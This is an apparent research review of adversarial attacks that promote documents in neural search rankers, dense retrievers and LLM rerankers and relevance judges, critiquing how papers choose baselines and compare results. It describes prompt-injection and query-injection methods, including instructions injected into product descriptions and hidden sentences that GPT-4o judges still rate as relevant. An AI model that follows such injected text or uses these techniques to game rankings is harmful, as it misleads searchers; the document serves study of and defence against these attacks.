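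Architecture made the largest difference to vulnerability. Flan-T5 is an encoder-decoder, in which one part of the network reads the whole input in both directions and another writes the answer. The other models in the table whose design is public process text from left to right in a single network. Yin and colleagues suggest that reading in both directions makes Flan-T5 less sensitive to an instruction at the end of the text. But Flan-T5 was the only encoder-decoder family they tested, and it failed to produce usable rankings in the listwise scheme even without an attack. It may resist injected instructions partly because it follows unfamiliar instructions poorly. A mixture-of-experts version of Qwen3, which activates only some of its parameters for each token, was as vulnerable as an ordinary model of similar total size.

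In the setwise scheme, injected text usually worked better at the end than at the start, the opposite of what Wang and colleagues found for triggers on BERT rankers. Success rates were highest on DBpedia, whose documents average 50 words, and lower on Touché-2020, where they average 292. Yin and colleagues suggest that the injected text has less influence when it makes up a smaller share of the document. SciFact is an exception, with shorter documents than Touché but lower success rates. They attribute this to SciFact's simpler relevance labels, which affect how the test sets are put together.

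A second experiment measured the damage to a full ranking with nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is highest when the most relevant documents come first. BM25 retrieved 1,000 passages, and the LLM reranked the top 100 in the setwise scheme. On average, the attacks cut the score from 0.66 to 0.29, well below the 0.51 of BM25 without reranking, though Flan-T5's score did not fall. Yin and colleagues added the injected text to every candidate labelled irrelevant, which they acknowledge a real attacker could rarely do. An attacker would need to know the labels and control dozens of pages, but someone promoting one page usually controls only that page. The experiment therefore measures how badly the reranker can fail, not how far a single page would rise.

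A document with injected text also has to be retrieved before it can be reranked. In a later study of product search, *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-indexed the edited documents and ran the whole search again, passing only ten products to the reranker. They attacked the product that the reranker had originally placed tenth. With a fixed instruction added to its description, the product stayed among the ten in 50.5% of cases with BM25 retrieval and 68.0% with a dense retriever. This instruction was the strongest of the seven attacks when the candidate list was frozen, but the extra text dilutes the product's match with the query. When a language model wrote and refined the injected text for each product, 87.0% to 98.5% of the products stayed among the ten.

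## How strong is simply adding the query?

Most of the attacks described so far need a surrogate model, a trained text generator or many calls to the victim. Query+ only copies the user's query to the start of the page. It needs no knowledge of the victim and keeps all of the page's text. On the usual MS MARCO targets, it beats most of the optimised attacks.

In an example from Chen and colleagues, the query is "what age can you wear baby on back in a carrier?" and a passage about bonding with a baby starts at rank 88. Putting the query in front of the passage lifts it to rank 2. Brittle-BERT and PAT also lift it to rank 2 when their surrogate closely imitates the victim, and IDEM lifts it to rank 1. With weaker surrogates, IDEM picks the sentence "You can and should be wearing baby on back in a carrier", which is nearly the query rewritten as a statement, and the passage ends at rank 9.

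The result isn't surprising for a cross-encoder, since Query+ gives every query word an exact match at the start of the document.

### Query+ against the optimised attacks

The table shows how many targets each method brought into the MiniLM cross-encoder's top ten in experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Bigdeli and colleagues. The close surrogate was trained on many of the victim's rankings, the weak surrogate on few, and the generic ranker on none.

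| Method | Ranker that guides the attack | Easy-5 | Hard-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query+ | None | 86.9% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4, one prompt | None | 65.0% | 28.7% |
| PAT | Close surrogate | 30.6% | 6.2% |
| Brittle-BERT | Close surrogate | 81.3% | 61.5% |
| Brittle-BERT | Generic ranker | 43.4% | 17.7% |
| IDEM | Close surrogate | 87.4% | 54.3% |
| IDEM | Weak surrogate | 74.8% | 39.6% |
| IDEM | Generic ranker | 65.3% | 29.1% |
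| EMPRA | Close surrogate | 95.6% | 64.9% |
| EMPRA | Weak surrogate | 83.1% | 47.5% |
| EMPRA | Generic ranker | 74.3% | 35.1% |

IDEM beats Query+ in only one of its three conditions, the close surrogate, where it leads by half a point on Easy-5 (about 25 of the 5,000 targets) and by 6.5 points on Hard-5. A smaller version of IDEM, which chooses among 100 sentences instead of 500, trails Query+ even with the close surrogate, at 77.9% on Easy-5 and 41.4% on Hard-5.

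Chen and colleagues nevertheless write that IDEM has the best attack results "among all baselines" with the two weaker rankers. That is true only if Query+, which is in the same table, doesn't count as a baseline. Bigdeli and colleagues note that IDEM doesn't outperform Query+ in most scenarios.

EMPRA has a clearer advantage over Query+ with the close surrogate, leading by 8.7 points on Easy-5 and 17.1 on Hard-5. It did not beat Query+ with any other ranker that Bigdeli and colleagues tried, though on Hard-5 it came within 0.3 points with both the best generic ranker and the weak surrogate.

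Query+ does even better on the average number of places gained. It raised Hard-5 targets by 955.1 places, compared with 948.4 for EMPRA and 933.0 for IDEM, both with the close surrogate. Only Brittle-BERT gained more, at 965.5. Query+ moves nearly every unrelated passage most of the way up the list, but fewer of them reach the top ten.

The optimised attacks also take much longer. Chen and colleagues timed attacks on 5,000 passages using one graphics card. The smaller version of IDEM took 11.3 hours and Brittle-BERT took nearly 800. Both brought fewer Easy-5 targets into the top ten than Query+, which needs no computation.

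Query+ already beat PAT by a wide margin when Liu and colleagues tested both in *Order-Disorder*. Against MiniLM, Query+ moved 68.4% of their bottom-ranked targets into the top 20, while PAT moved 4.6%. Against a large BERT ranker, the figures were 74.0% and 7.2%.

Query+ also does best at the start of a passage. Liu and colleagues report top-100 rates of 81.8% at the start, 64.8% in the middle and 61.8% at the end. (The first figure may be an error, since their main results give 89.8% for the top 100 and 81.8% for the top 50.) Even at the end, Query+ did far better than PAT did at any position.

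### Asking a language model once

The GPT-4 baseline tests how well an attack works when the attacker simply asks a model to write it. Bigdeli and colleagues gave GPT-4 the query and the passage, and told it to make the passage rank high while keeping its content and structure. The prompt included no competing passages.

GPT-4 did far better than PAT and PRADA in every condition. But Brittle-BERT with the close surrogate beat GPT-4 by 16 points on Easy-5 and 33 on Hard-5, although Bigdeli and colleagues write that GPT-4 surpasses the trigger-based and word-level methods.

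GPT-4 was less reliable than Query+. About 6% of its Easy-5 passages failed to rise in the ranking, whereas Query+ raised nearly all of them. GPT-4 also made the passages harder to read. The estimated school grade needed to read the Easy-5 passages rose from 9.8 to 11.0 with GPT-4, compared with 9.6 with Query+.

This baseline's results depend on the language model it uses. Bigdeli and colleagues used a preview version of GPT-4 from late 2023, and a current model might well score higher with the same prompt. A new attack may therefore beat their figures because it uses a better language model, not a better method.

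### Word-level baselines against dense retrievers

Term spamming and TF-IDF substitution are the usual simple baselines in work on dense retrievers. In the version that Wei and colleagues describe, term spamming overwrites words in the document with query words, starting at a random point. Unlike Query+, it erases part of the original text. TF-IDF substitution replaces the document's most important words with synonyms, measuring importance by TF-IDF with respect to the query. TF-IDF is high for words that are frequent in a document but rare in the collection.

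Wei and colleagues measured how often each method moved a target into the retriever's top 10 for web documents or top 100 for passages. The passages started much lower than the web documents, with even the Easy ones below rank 1,000.

| Method | Documents: Easy | Middle | Hard | Passages: Easy | Middle | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF substitution | 16.0% | 11.1% | 4.2% | 10.2% | 6.4% | 2.1% |
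| Term spamming | 37.8% | 27.2% | 15.1% | 28.6% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| PAT | 26.5% | 13.7% | 7.9% | 16.4% | 9.4% | 5.3% |
| PRADA | 28.4% | 18.5% | 11.2% | 28.4% | 13.8% | 10.6% |
| MCARA | 43.5% | 28.1% | 24.4% | 20.1% | 22.7% | 15.3% |

On web documents, term spamming beats PAT and PRADA at every level but trails MCARA, by less than one point on Middle documents. On Hard documents, it comes within half a point of SentAttack's synonym replacement used alone.

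Term spamming is less effective on passages. It still beats PAT throughout, but it only ties with PRADA on Easy targets and loses to it on Hard ones. The same happens under the looser criterion of reaching the top 1,000, where term spamming succeeded with 27.6% of the Hard passages and PRADA with 31.5%. MCARA beats term spamming everywhere except on Easy passages in the top 100. That exception may be an error, because MCARA's 20.1% there is lower than its result on the more difficult Middle targets.

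PAT and PRADA were built for rerankers, so their losses to term spamming mainly show that they adapt badly to dense retrievers. SentAttack beats term spamming by a wide margin at every level.

TF-IDF substitution is the weakest method in every column. It replaces the words that matter for the query with synonyms, so it may remove exact matches that were helping the document rank. Beating only this baseline is very weak evidence that an attack is effective.

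### The query in an unrelated passage

The tests above start from passages that a search had already found for the query, or that have at least some rank for it. *Illusions of Relevance* (Tamber and Lin, 2025) uses a harder test that starts from random MS MARCO passages. It inserts the query at the start, middle or end of the passage and repeats it up to three times. This attack, called query injection, is the same as Query+ when it places a single copy at the start. A second version, keyword injection, leaves function words such as "the" and "does" out of the inserted query.

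The experiments used the TREC 2019 and 2020 queries, with five random passages for each. Retrievers ranked the edited passage against the whole collection, and rerankers ranked it against the top 100 passages from BM25. The third group, LLM relevance judges, graded it from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). The table shows how often the edited passage reached the top five or received a grade of 2 or 3. All the inserted text is at the start of the passage.

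| Model | Type | Query once | Query three times | Keywords once | Keywords three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-base | Retriever | 1.6% | 42.9% | 1.0% | 19.4% |
| BGE-large | Retriever | 1.4% | 34.0% | 0.6% | 15.1% |
| E5, fine-tuned | Retriever | 0.0% | 46.8% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| E5, not fine-tuned | Retriever | 18.4% | 37.5% | 5.4% | 13.2% |
| Arctic-base | Retriever | 4.3% | 42.5% | 2.1% | 24.7% |
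| MiniLM | Reranker | 36.9% | 50.9% | 28.0% | 37.9% |
| MonoT5-base | Reranker | 26.6% | 61.2% | 22.9% | 42.5% |
| MonoT5-large | Reranker | 25.6% | 57.1% | 16.3% | 31.8% |
| RankT5-base | Reranker | 8.5% | 42.5% | 6.8% | 34.6% |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | Judge | 1.4% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | Judge | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.0% |

Adding one copy of the query to a random passage puts it in the top five more than a third of the time with MiniLM, the usual target, and puts it first 13.0% of the time. The other rerankers are less vulnerable to a single copy, but three copies work against them too.

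Adding one copy of the query hardly affects most dense retrievers, probably because one short question changes the passage's vector too little to move it above millions of others. Three copies make up a much larger share of the text. Passages made of random words were even easier to promote. With three copies of the query, 74.6% of them reached BGE-base's top five, compared with 42.9% of real passages. Tamber and Lin suggest this is because a random passage has no topic of its own to compete with the query.

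Adding the query to the start of the passage usually worked best, and moving it to the end cut MiniLM's top-five rate from 36.9% to 15.1%. But RankT5 was most affected by a query in the middle, and the E5 model without fine-tuning was most affected by one at the end.

Inserting the query had almost no effect on the judges, so Query+ is not a strong baseline against every kind of model. A different simple attack worked on them. When Tamber and Lin put a random, unrelated sentence in front of a passage that answered the query, GPT-4o still gave the passage a 2 or 3 in 97.9% of cases and a perfect 3 in 53.2%. An attacker can therefore hide a one-sentence message in a good answer.

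A language model can write that answer too. Tamber and Lin asked GPT-4o for a perfectly relevant passage of about 100 words and put the random sentence in front. These passages ranked in the top five in 65% to 84% of cases across the four rerankers, and GPT-4o, used as a judge, gave them a perfect grade 98.6% of the time. The attacker has to plant a new page, so these rates aren't directly comparable with those for promoting an existing one.

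### Is Query+ too easy to spot?

The main objection to Query+ is that search engines can detect it easily, and Liu and colleagues used this objection to argue for PAT. Chen and colleagues also describe Query+ as a baseline that ignores how visible the attack is, but their own measurements only partly support the objection.

| Text | Perplexity (Hard-5) | Grammarly quality score (higher is better) | Share of ratings "normal" |
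|---|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 50.5 | 59 | 0.69 |
| Query+ | 67.5 | 49 | 0.36 |
| PRADA | 154.4 | 22 | 0.45 |
| Brittle-BERT | 152.5 | 41 | 0.50 |
| PAT | 71.4 | 52 | 0.55 |
| IDEM (500 sentences) | 54.9 | 57 | 0.64 |

With the close surrogate, Query+ raises perplexity by 17 points on Hard-5 and by 8 on Easy-5, less than PAT, PRADA or Brittle-BERT on either set. A perplexity filter strict enough to catch most Query+ passages would catch even more of PRADA's and Brittle-BERT's. Grammarly also rates Query+ well above those two and only slightly below PAT. On these tests, the objection applies more to some of the optimised attacks than to Query+.

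Human readers notice the added query. Only 36% of the ratings for Query+ passages were "normal", compared with 69% for the untouched originals, and no other method did worse. But each figure comes from only 64 ratings, so the gap between Query+ and PRADA is about six ratings. The gap between Query+ and the originals is about 21 ratings, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

Liu and colleagues found a larger difference. Their three annotators judged 10% of the Query+ passages normal and 70% of PAT's, but rated the inserted query more fluent than PAT's triggers (4.78 out of 5, compared with 4.35). The query reads well, but people notice that it has nothing to do with the passage that follows.

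A spam detector with access to the query can also detect the added query, but much of PAT's advantage depends on how strict the filter is. At the strictest setting Liu and colleagues used, the gap between the detection rates for PAT and query addition shrank to 12 points.

Tamber and Lin trained a classifier on examples of injected text. It missed at most 2.2% of the passages with an inserted query in any of seven test collections, but it flagged 1.2% of ordinary MS MARCO passages, or roughly 100,000 in a collection of 8.8 million. A second classifier, trained the same way on queries but with a different set of injected sentences, missed 11.6% of query injections on one collection of scientific claims.

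Fine-tuning can make a retriever resist query injection, but it can also lower ranking quality. Tamber and Lin fine-tuned BGE-base to push passages with injected queries away from the query. On the TREC 2019 queries, the top-five rate of query injection, averaged over versions of the attack, fell from 19.3% to 0.1% with no loss of ranking quality. On a collection of finance questions, however, ranking quality (nDCG@10) fell from 0.41 to 0.26. Fine-tuning without the attacked passages left it at 0.40, so nearly all of the loss came from the defence.

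Liu and colleagues also expected Query+ to work less well on real search engines, whose rankers learn from large numbers of users' queries, but they didn't test this. The judges' resistance in *Illusions of Relevance* makes their expectation plausible for some models, but results from judges that grade one passage at a time may not carry over to search engines.

### Why it belongs in the table anyway

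Query+ is therefore a poor choice for an attacker who expects people to read the page, but it is a useful baseline because it shows how much of an attack's gain needs no optimisation. Without the Query+ row, IDEM's 87.4% would seem to come from its sentence generator and surrogate, but copying the query achieves almost the same result. IDEM does improve on Query+ on Easy-5, but by adding text that people and filters are less likely to notice rather than by being a stronger attack.

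The comparison also shows how much disguising the attack weakens it. On Easy-5, IDEM scores 12 points lower than Query+ with the weak surrogate and 22 points lower with the generic ranker. Whether the disguise is worth that loss depends on how likely someone is to check the page.

Query+ needs the exact wording of the query, which an attacker rarely knows. IDEM, EMPRA and the GPT-4 prompt also receive that wording, and Chen and colleagues and Bigdeli and colleagues test each edited passage on the query it was edited for, so this limitation applies to all of these attacks. Keyword injection requires a little less knowledge, since the attacker only has to guess the main words, and it still put 28.0% of random passages into MiniLM's top five.

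A paper can deal with the remaining difference by reporting Query+ and stating the specific constraint it breaks. "Not imperceptible" is too vague, since Query+ has a lower perplexity than several attacks described as hard to notice. Human raters can test whether an attack "inserts a sentence that readers recognise as foreign to the passage". CRAFT's ban on inserting the query is clearer still, and Query+ breaks it by definition.

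Another version of Query+ would meet more of the constraints. Chen and colleagues mention that IDEM's placement step could choose where the query goes, although they put it at the start because the attack is usually strongest there. They could also have added the query to IDEM's 500 candidate sentences and used the coherence and relevance scores to choose among them. If IDEM then selected the query for most passages, its generated sentences would add little to the attack beyond what the query already provides.

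## How do papers choose their baselines?

A claim to beat earlier attacks depends on which attacks the authors ran and how well they ran them. The table lists the baselines in the papers that introduced nine of the attacks.

| New attack | What it changes | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| PRADA (2022) | Words | Simple word edits such as term spamming and random replacement |
| PAT (2022) | Adds a trigger | Query+ and HotFlip, among others |
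| IDEM (2023) | Adds a sentence | Query+, PRADA, Brittle-BERT, PAT |
| EMPRA (2024) | Adds generated text | Query+, one GPT-4 prompt, PRADA, Brittle-BERT, PAT, IDEM |
| AttChain (2024) | Rewrites the document | Term spamming, PRADA, PAT, IDEM |
| FSAP (2025) | Writes a new document | Four other ways of prompting a language model |
| One-word attack (2026) | One word | PRADA |
| CRAFT (2026) | Adds a sentence | PRADA, Brittle-BERT, PAT, IDEM, EMPRA, AttChain |
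| SentAttack (2026) | Adds a document and swaps words | TF-IDF substitution, term spamming, PRADA, PAT, MCARA |

PRADA is a baseline in six of the seven papers published after 2022, and PAT in five. They are also the weakest of the published attacks, so beating them is weak evidence that a new attack is strong. In Bigdeli and colleagues' tests of CRAFT, PRADA brought 1.2% of the Easy-5 targets into the top ten and PAT 1.4%, compared with 32.1% for IDEM. Term spamming can beat both. In Liu and colleagues' tests of AttChain against a BERT reranker, it put 84.3% of the Easy web documents in the top ten, compared with 78.1% for PAT and 69.3% for PRADA.

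The newer attacks have had few outside tests. Among these nine papers, EMPRA and AttChain are baselines only in CRAFT. Bigdeli was the first author of both CRAFT and EMPRA, so nobody outside EMPRA's team has run it in these papers. Query+ appears in three of the papers, none of them from 2026.

### An old problem in information retrieval

Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009), in *Improvements That Don't Add Up*, collected results on TREC test collections from a decade of papers at two leading conferences. Dozens of papers reported improvements, often statistically significant, but there was little evidence that search had improved over the decade. The main reason was weak baselines. Many baselines scored below the median system from the original TREC evaluation, and only a handful of experiments beat the best of those systems. A paper could therefore report a real gain over its own baseline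 and still perform worse than systems from years earlier.

Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019) did a similar check on neural rankers in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*. On a widely used collection of news articles, they found no upward trend in published results, and the best results were about ten years old. They then used five neural models to rerank the output of a strong baseline, and only one improved it significantly.

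Armstrong and colleagues recommended that researchers regularly compare new results with the best earlier ones and described an online database of search results for this purpose.

### Why papers leave methods out

Papers often pick one or two methods for each kind of edit. For CRAFT, Bigdeli and colleagues sorted their baselines into word-level, trigger-level, sentence-level and document-level attacks. This covers the range of techniques, but it can miss the strongest rival. On Easy-5 targets from MS MARCO, CRAFT's top-10 rate was one point above EMPRA's, which is not statistically significant. If they had used only IDEM to represent sentence-level attacks, the best baseline would have been AttChain, and CRAFT would have led by ten points.

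The best baseline also changes with the data. AttChain was the strongest baseline on the Hard-5 targets from MS MARCO, where its top-10 rate was 1.5 points above EMPRA's. On the TREC 2019 queries, EMPRA led AttChain by 44.2% to 35.0%, with almost the same result on the 2020 queries. A paper that uses only one strong baseline could end up with one that does badly on its data.

Papers may leave out simple baselines because they don't fit into a list of edit types. CRAFT's rule against inserting the query would justify leaving out Query+, but not a plain request to a language model. Testing CRAFT's own language model with a single prompt before training would have shown how much the training adds.

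Bigdeli and colleagues left out RL-MARA because they couldn't rebuild it without public code. They ran AttChain instead, a later attack from the group that developed RL-MARA. Leaving a method out is better than running a poor copy of it. But Liu and colleagues didn't compare AttChain with RL-MARA either, so neither paper shows that the newer attack is stronger.

The claim that CRAFT outperforms "state-of-the-art baselines" therefore means that it outperforms six attacks with public code. That is a useful result, but it doesn't show that CRAFT is the strongest attack, because the comparison leaves out attacks without public code.

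Bigdeli and colleagues did not use any published ranking attack as a baseline for FSAP because, they explain, those attacks edit an existing document and FSAP writes a new one. Two of their baselines rewrite or paraphrase a harmful page. The resulting pages often outranked fewer than half of the helpful pages, and in many cases did worse than the original harmful pages. Pages from a third baseline, which reverses the facts in a helpful page, outranked between 59% and 72%. The only close competitor was a plain request for a page that takes a given position. Without that baseline, FSAP would have appeared to beat every alternative by a wide margin.

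The difference in task doesn't fully justify leaving out ranking attacks, though. The test pool already contained harmful pages written by people, so Bigdeli and colleagues could have run EMPRA on those pages and counted how many helpful pages each one then outranked, which is the measure they used for FSAP. This would not work for an attacker with no harmful page on the topic to start from, which is the case one version of FSAP is designed for.

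The usual reason to leave out Query+ is that people notice the added query. That reason is weaker for SentAttack, because Wei and colleagues state that their attack doesn't have to be strictly imperceptible.

Karmakar and colleagues compare their one-word attack only with PRADA. They cite AttChain and RL-MARA, but note that these aim for high success rates without trying to keep the edits small. PRADA doesn't keep them very small either, since it changed 12.3% of a document's tokens on the TREC 2019 queries with the BERT reranker.

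A closer baseline would be another one-word attack, such as PRADA limited to a single replacement or Brittle-BERT limited to a single token. Karmakar and colleagues had white-box access, so they could have run Brittle-BERT's search directly on the ranker. Their experiment shows that one word is often enough to raise a document's rank, but not that the query center is a better choice than a word found by gradient search.

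### Running a baseline from its official code

For CRAFT, Bigdeli and colleagues ran all six baselines from the official code with the settings in the original papers. Other researchers can repeat such a comparison, and it avoids reimplementation errors. It is fair if the published settings suit the new experiment, but they don't always. Liu and colleagues chose AttChain's settings for web documents in lists of 100, whereas CRAFT's tests use short passages in lists of 1,000.

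The published settings also include the language model, and AttChain's original models are older than CRAFT's. If Bigdeli and colleagues kept the older models, some of CRAFT's lead may come from using a model that writes better.

Official code doesn't always reproduce the published results. When Li and colleagues reran the corpus-poisoning code from Zhong and colleagues, they found one retriever far more vulnerable than the original paper reported. Authors can catch such problems by first repeating an experiment from the baseline's paper.

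Chen and colleagues did this kind of check for IDEM and found that PRADA's success rate on other random targets was close to the published one, especially against a weaker victim ranker. They also trained a separate surrogate for PAT, which needs a ranker with two output classes instead of one. For Brittle-BERT, they chose the local version with the tokens at the start, which usually works best.

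### Adapting a baseline to another victim

Wei and colleagues adapted PRADA and PAT from rerankers to dense retrievers. They kept PRADA's hinge loss and computed it against the candidate documents. For PAT, they compared the target with only the first result, while the original attack used the top three passages joined together.

Wei and colleagues write in their introduction that attacks on rerankers "cannot be directly transferred" to dense retrievers. Two of their five baselines are attacks of this type, and term spamming beat both in nearly every test. MCARA is the only baseline designed for dense retrievers, so that comparison matters most. An adapted baseline is useful alongside an attack built for the victim model, but it is weak evidence without one. It also needs to be tuned for its new task, since its original settings were chosen for a different kind of model.

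Adaptation can also help the baseline. Karmakar and colleagues lacked the computing power to run PRADA with a surrogate, so they gave it the victim's gradients instead. PRADA tends to do slightly better that way, so the change is unlikely to have made the one-word attack look stronger than it is.

### Reusing figures from an earlier paper

In EMPRA's main comparison table, the rows for Query+, PRADA, Brittle-BERT, PAT and IDEM contain 90 figures for success, rank and perplexity. After rounding, all 90 match the ones Chen and colleagues published for IDEM. EMPRA's text also gives 33.2% for Brittle-BERT, which isn't in its own table but is in IDEM's, for the surrogate trained on 200 queries.

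IDEM samples its sentences at random, so a new run would almost certainly have given different numbers. But Bigdeli and colleagues seem to have had the attacked passages as well as the numbers, since they measured the passages' reading level and tested them on two more victim models. The most likely explanation is that they used the same queries and targets as Chen and colleagues, reused the attacked passages, and ran only their own attack and the GPT-4 prompt.

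If so, the comparison is sound, and in one respect better than a rerun, because every method attacks the same targets. Skipping the rerun also saves a lot of computing time, especially for a method as slow as Brittle-BERT. Shared passages like these could serve the same purpose as the database Armstrong and colleagues described. They would also help with methods like RL-MARA, because a researcher can rank an attacked passage without the code that produced it.

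Bigdeli and colleagues don't mention the reuse when they describe their baselines, so a reader could mistake the second table for a confirmation of the first. PRADA's 3.5% on Easy-5 appears in both papers but is probably a single measurement.

Reusing figures is unsound when the targets differ. SentAttack reports MCARA figures that match those from the 2023 study, but its targets are probably different, so the gap between the two attacks could partly reflect easier or harder targets.

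### Tuning the new attack but not the baselines

Authors usually try several settings for their own method and one for each baseline. IDEM's results show how much the choice of setting can matter. Using the close surrogate, Chen and colleagues tried four versions of the short phrase before the gap that BART fills. The table gives the share of targets that reached the top ten when IDEM chose among 100 or 500 sentences.

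| Phrase before the gap | Easy-5, 100 sentences | Easy-5, 500 sentences | Hard-5, 100 sentences | Hard-5, 500 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It is known that" | 77.9% | 87.4% | 41.4% | 54.3% |
| "The fact is that" | 77.2% | 87.0% | 37.2% | 50.1% |
| "We know that" | 74.4% | 85.7% | 33.9% | 47.4% |
| "It is about that" | 60.9% | 75.5% | 20.0% | 33.5% |

With 100 sentences, changing one word from "about" to "known" raised the Easy-5 rate by 17 points. With 500 sentences, IDEM would have scored below Query+ on both target sets if it had used either of the two weaker phrases.

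Chen and colleagues appear to have chosen the phrase "It is known that" using the test queries. They write that it became the default because it produced the best attack results, and the results for it are identical to IDEM's main results on every measure. They don't mention a separate set of queries for choosing it.

This probably inflated IDEM's score only a little. On Easy-5 with 500 sentences, the best two phrases differ by 0.4 points, or about 20 of the 5,000 targets, so chance may have decided which came first. The worst phrase scored too far below them for chance to explain, and it would very likely have done worse on other queries too. The larger problem is that PAT, PRADA and Brittle-BERT didn't get a similar search.

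IDEM's weight α raises the same concern. Chen and colleagues set α separately for each target set, and according to their own analysis, the top-10 rate on each set starts to fall at the chosen value. PAT has comparable weights for its two disguise terms, which also lower the rank it achieves. But Chen and colleagues kept PAT's published settings, so PAT was not tuned to trade some of its disguise for a higher rank on the Hard-5 targets.

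Whether SentAttack beats its baselines depends on the minimum similarity it requires between a word and its synonym replacement. Wei and colleagues set this to 0.8, and 64.7% of a mixed set of passages reached the top 1,000. At 0.9, the rate fell to 38.4%, below MCARA's 60.5% and term spamming's 52.0%. They report no similar test for PRADA or MCARA, which also depend on a choice of synonyms.

The FSAP experiments avoid part of this problem because their main results don't use the setting that worked best on the test topics. Bigdeli and colleagues tried one to ten examples in the prompt and found that the attack improved up to about five, but they used no more than three for the main results.

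IDEM's main experiment left nearly 6,000 queries of the MS MARCO development set unused. Chen and colleagues could have tuned on a few hundred of these, comparing the four phrases and trying four settings of PAT's weights.

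## What must be equal for a fair comparison?

Two attacks can be hard to compare even when both are well tuned, because one may change more text than the other, use more information about the victim model, or test more drafts on it.

This problem first came up in research on attacking text classifiers. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) divided an attack into a search space (the edits it may make), a search algorithm that chooses among those edits, and a search budget that limits how often it may query the model. Papers that proposed a new algorithm often changed the search space too, so a higher success rate could have come from a better search or from looser limits on the edits. Yoo and colleagues therefore compared the algorithms again in identical search spaces. Ranking attacks differ from one another in all three parts, and also in what the attacker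 knows about the victim model and how much of the ranking the attacker can see.

### How much text may change

In the IDEM experiments, Chen and colleagues let PRADA replace at most 20 tokens and let Brittle-BERT and PAT add at most 12. IDEM could add up to 12 words, a slightly looser limit because a word can consist of several tokens. But when Bigdeli and colleagues later ran the same attacks as baselines for CRAFT, Brittle-BERT and IDEM both added an average of 11.6 tokens to Easy-5 passages.

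The CRAFT experiments set no common limit. The table shows the results on MS MARCO, with edit lengths for the Easy-5 passages. "All changes" counts insertions, deletions and replacements.

| Method | Tokens inserted | All changes | Easy-5 in top ten | Hard-5 in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 0.1 | 13.1 | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| PAT | 6.3 | 6.3 | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| Brittle-BERT | 11.6 | 11.6 | 12.9% | 4.2% |
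| IDEM | 11.6 | 11.6 | 32.1% | 8.3% |
| CRAFT (Llama) | 19.9 | 19.9 | 44.5% | 22.2% |
| AttChain | 22.4 | 38.8 | 34.5% | 12.2% |
| EMPRA | 29.8 | 29.8 | 43.5% | 10.7% |

CRAFT matches EMPRA on Easy-5 and doubles EMPRA's rate on Hard-5 with a third less text, so length can't explain its advantage there. The comparison with IDEM is less clear, because CRAFT inserts about 70% more text than IDEM. Raising IDEM's maximum sentence length from 12 words to 20 would have shown how much of the 12-point gap on Easy-5 comes from length.

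A rule against altering the original text doesn't limit how much an attack can add, although Bigdeli and colleagues argue that CRAFT's edits are limited by design because it only inserts text. AttChain has an explicit budget of 25 words, yet its passages ended up 38.8 tokens away from the originals. Some of that excess comes from counting tokens instead of words.

SentAttack, the attack on dense retrievers, has the loosest limit, since it joins a whole relevant document to the target. Wei and colleagues offer a simple model of why this helps. They assume that the vector of the joined text is roughly a weighted average of the two documents' vectors, where the weight $\alpha$ is the share of the words that come from the added document. If $s(q, d)$ is the target's similarity to the query and $s(q, c)$ that of the added document, then joining them raises the target's similarity by about

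$$\alpha\,\big[s(q, c) - s(q, d)\big].$$

In an invented example, the target has a similarity of 0.2 to the query and the added document has a similarity of 0.8. If the two texts are equally long, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the similarity rises by 0.30. If the attacker may add only 12 words of that document to a 58-word passage, $\alpha$ is 12/70 and the similarity rises by 0.10. A looser length limit therefore improves the attack even if the method stays the same.

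The version of SentAttack that only replaces words with synonyms is a better match for MCARA, which also replaces words. On passages, it got more Easy targets (84.2% against 83.1%) and Middle targets (76.4% against 57.3%) into the retriever's first 1,000 results than MCARA did, but fewer Hard targets (32.5% against 41.1%). The full SentAttack reached 54.9% on Hard targets, so its lead over MCARA there depends on the added document, although Wei and colleagues emphasise the method's strength on low-ranked targets. Even the synonym version isn't fully matched to MCARA, because its search stops at an iteration limit instead of at a fixed number of words.

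### Equal access, unequal edits

Karmakar and colleagues gave PRADA the same white-box access as the gradient version of their one-word attack, but they didn't match the number of edits.

| Reranker and queries | PRADA: success | PRADA: tokens changed | PRADA: places gained | One word: success | One word: tokens changed | One word: places gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, TREC 2019 | 96.69% | 12.30% | 17.84 | 90.97% | 1.49% | 12.97 |
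| BERT, TREC 2020 | 97.74% | 13.83% | 20.10 | 87.10% | 1.45% | 9.47 |
| T5, TREC 2019 | 69.78% | 9.70% | 11.61 | 65.18% | 1.15% | 11.78 |
| T5, TREC 2020 | 59.62% | 3.55% | 7.42 | 59.49% | 1.10% | 7.95 |

PRADA has the higher success rate in every row, but its lead grows with the amount of text it changes. The lead is 0.1 points when PRADA changes 3.55% of the tokens, 4.6 points at 9.70%, 5.7 at 12.30% and 10.6 at 13.83%. This pattern fits the idea that PRADA's lead comes from its larger edits, but it is suggestive at best, because there are only four cases and the reranker and queries also differ between them. Against T5, a single-word edit gained slightly more places than PRADA did.

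Running PRADA with limits of 1, 2, 5 and 20 words and reporting the success rate at each would be more informative than dividing the places gained by the number of tokens changed. That ratio wouldn't make the comparison fair, because an attack usually makes its most useful change first, so the attack with fewer edits would nearly always look more efficient.

The percentages also depend on how one counts. With BERT on the 2019 queries, inserting the word at the start of the document counts as changing 0.98% of the tokens, but inserting the same word at the best of 20 positions counts as changing 1.49%, possibly because a word inserted in the middle of another splits the other word into new tokens.

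### How well the attacker knows the victim

Chen and colleagues ran each attack with three surrogates, so theirs is the clearest test of how the attacker's knowledge affects the results. They trained the close and weak surrogates on every pair of a higher and a lower result among the victim's top 29 for each query, or 406 pairs per query. The close surrogate used 6,837 queries (about 2.8 million pairs) and the weak one used 200 (81,200 pairs). The paper's appendix swaps these two sizes. The third surrogate, a generic ranker, was trained on 3.72 million pairs from Natural Questions.

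The table compares each surrogate with the victim and gives the share of Easy-5 targets that each attack brought into the top ten.

| | Close surrogate | Weak surrogate | Generic ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the victim's top ten | 73.1% | 41.0% | 27.3% |
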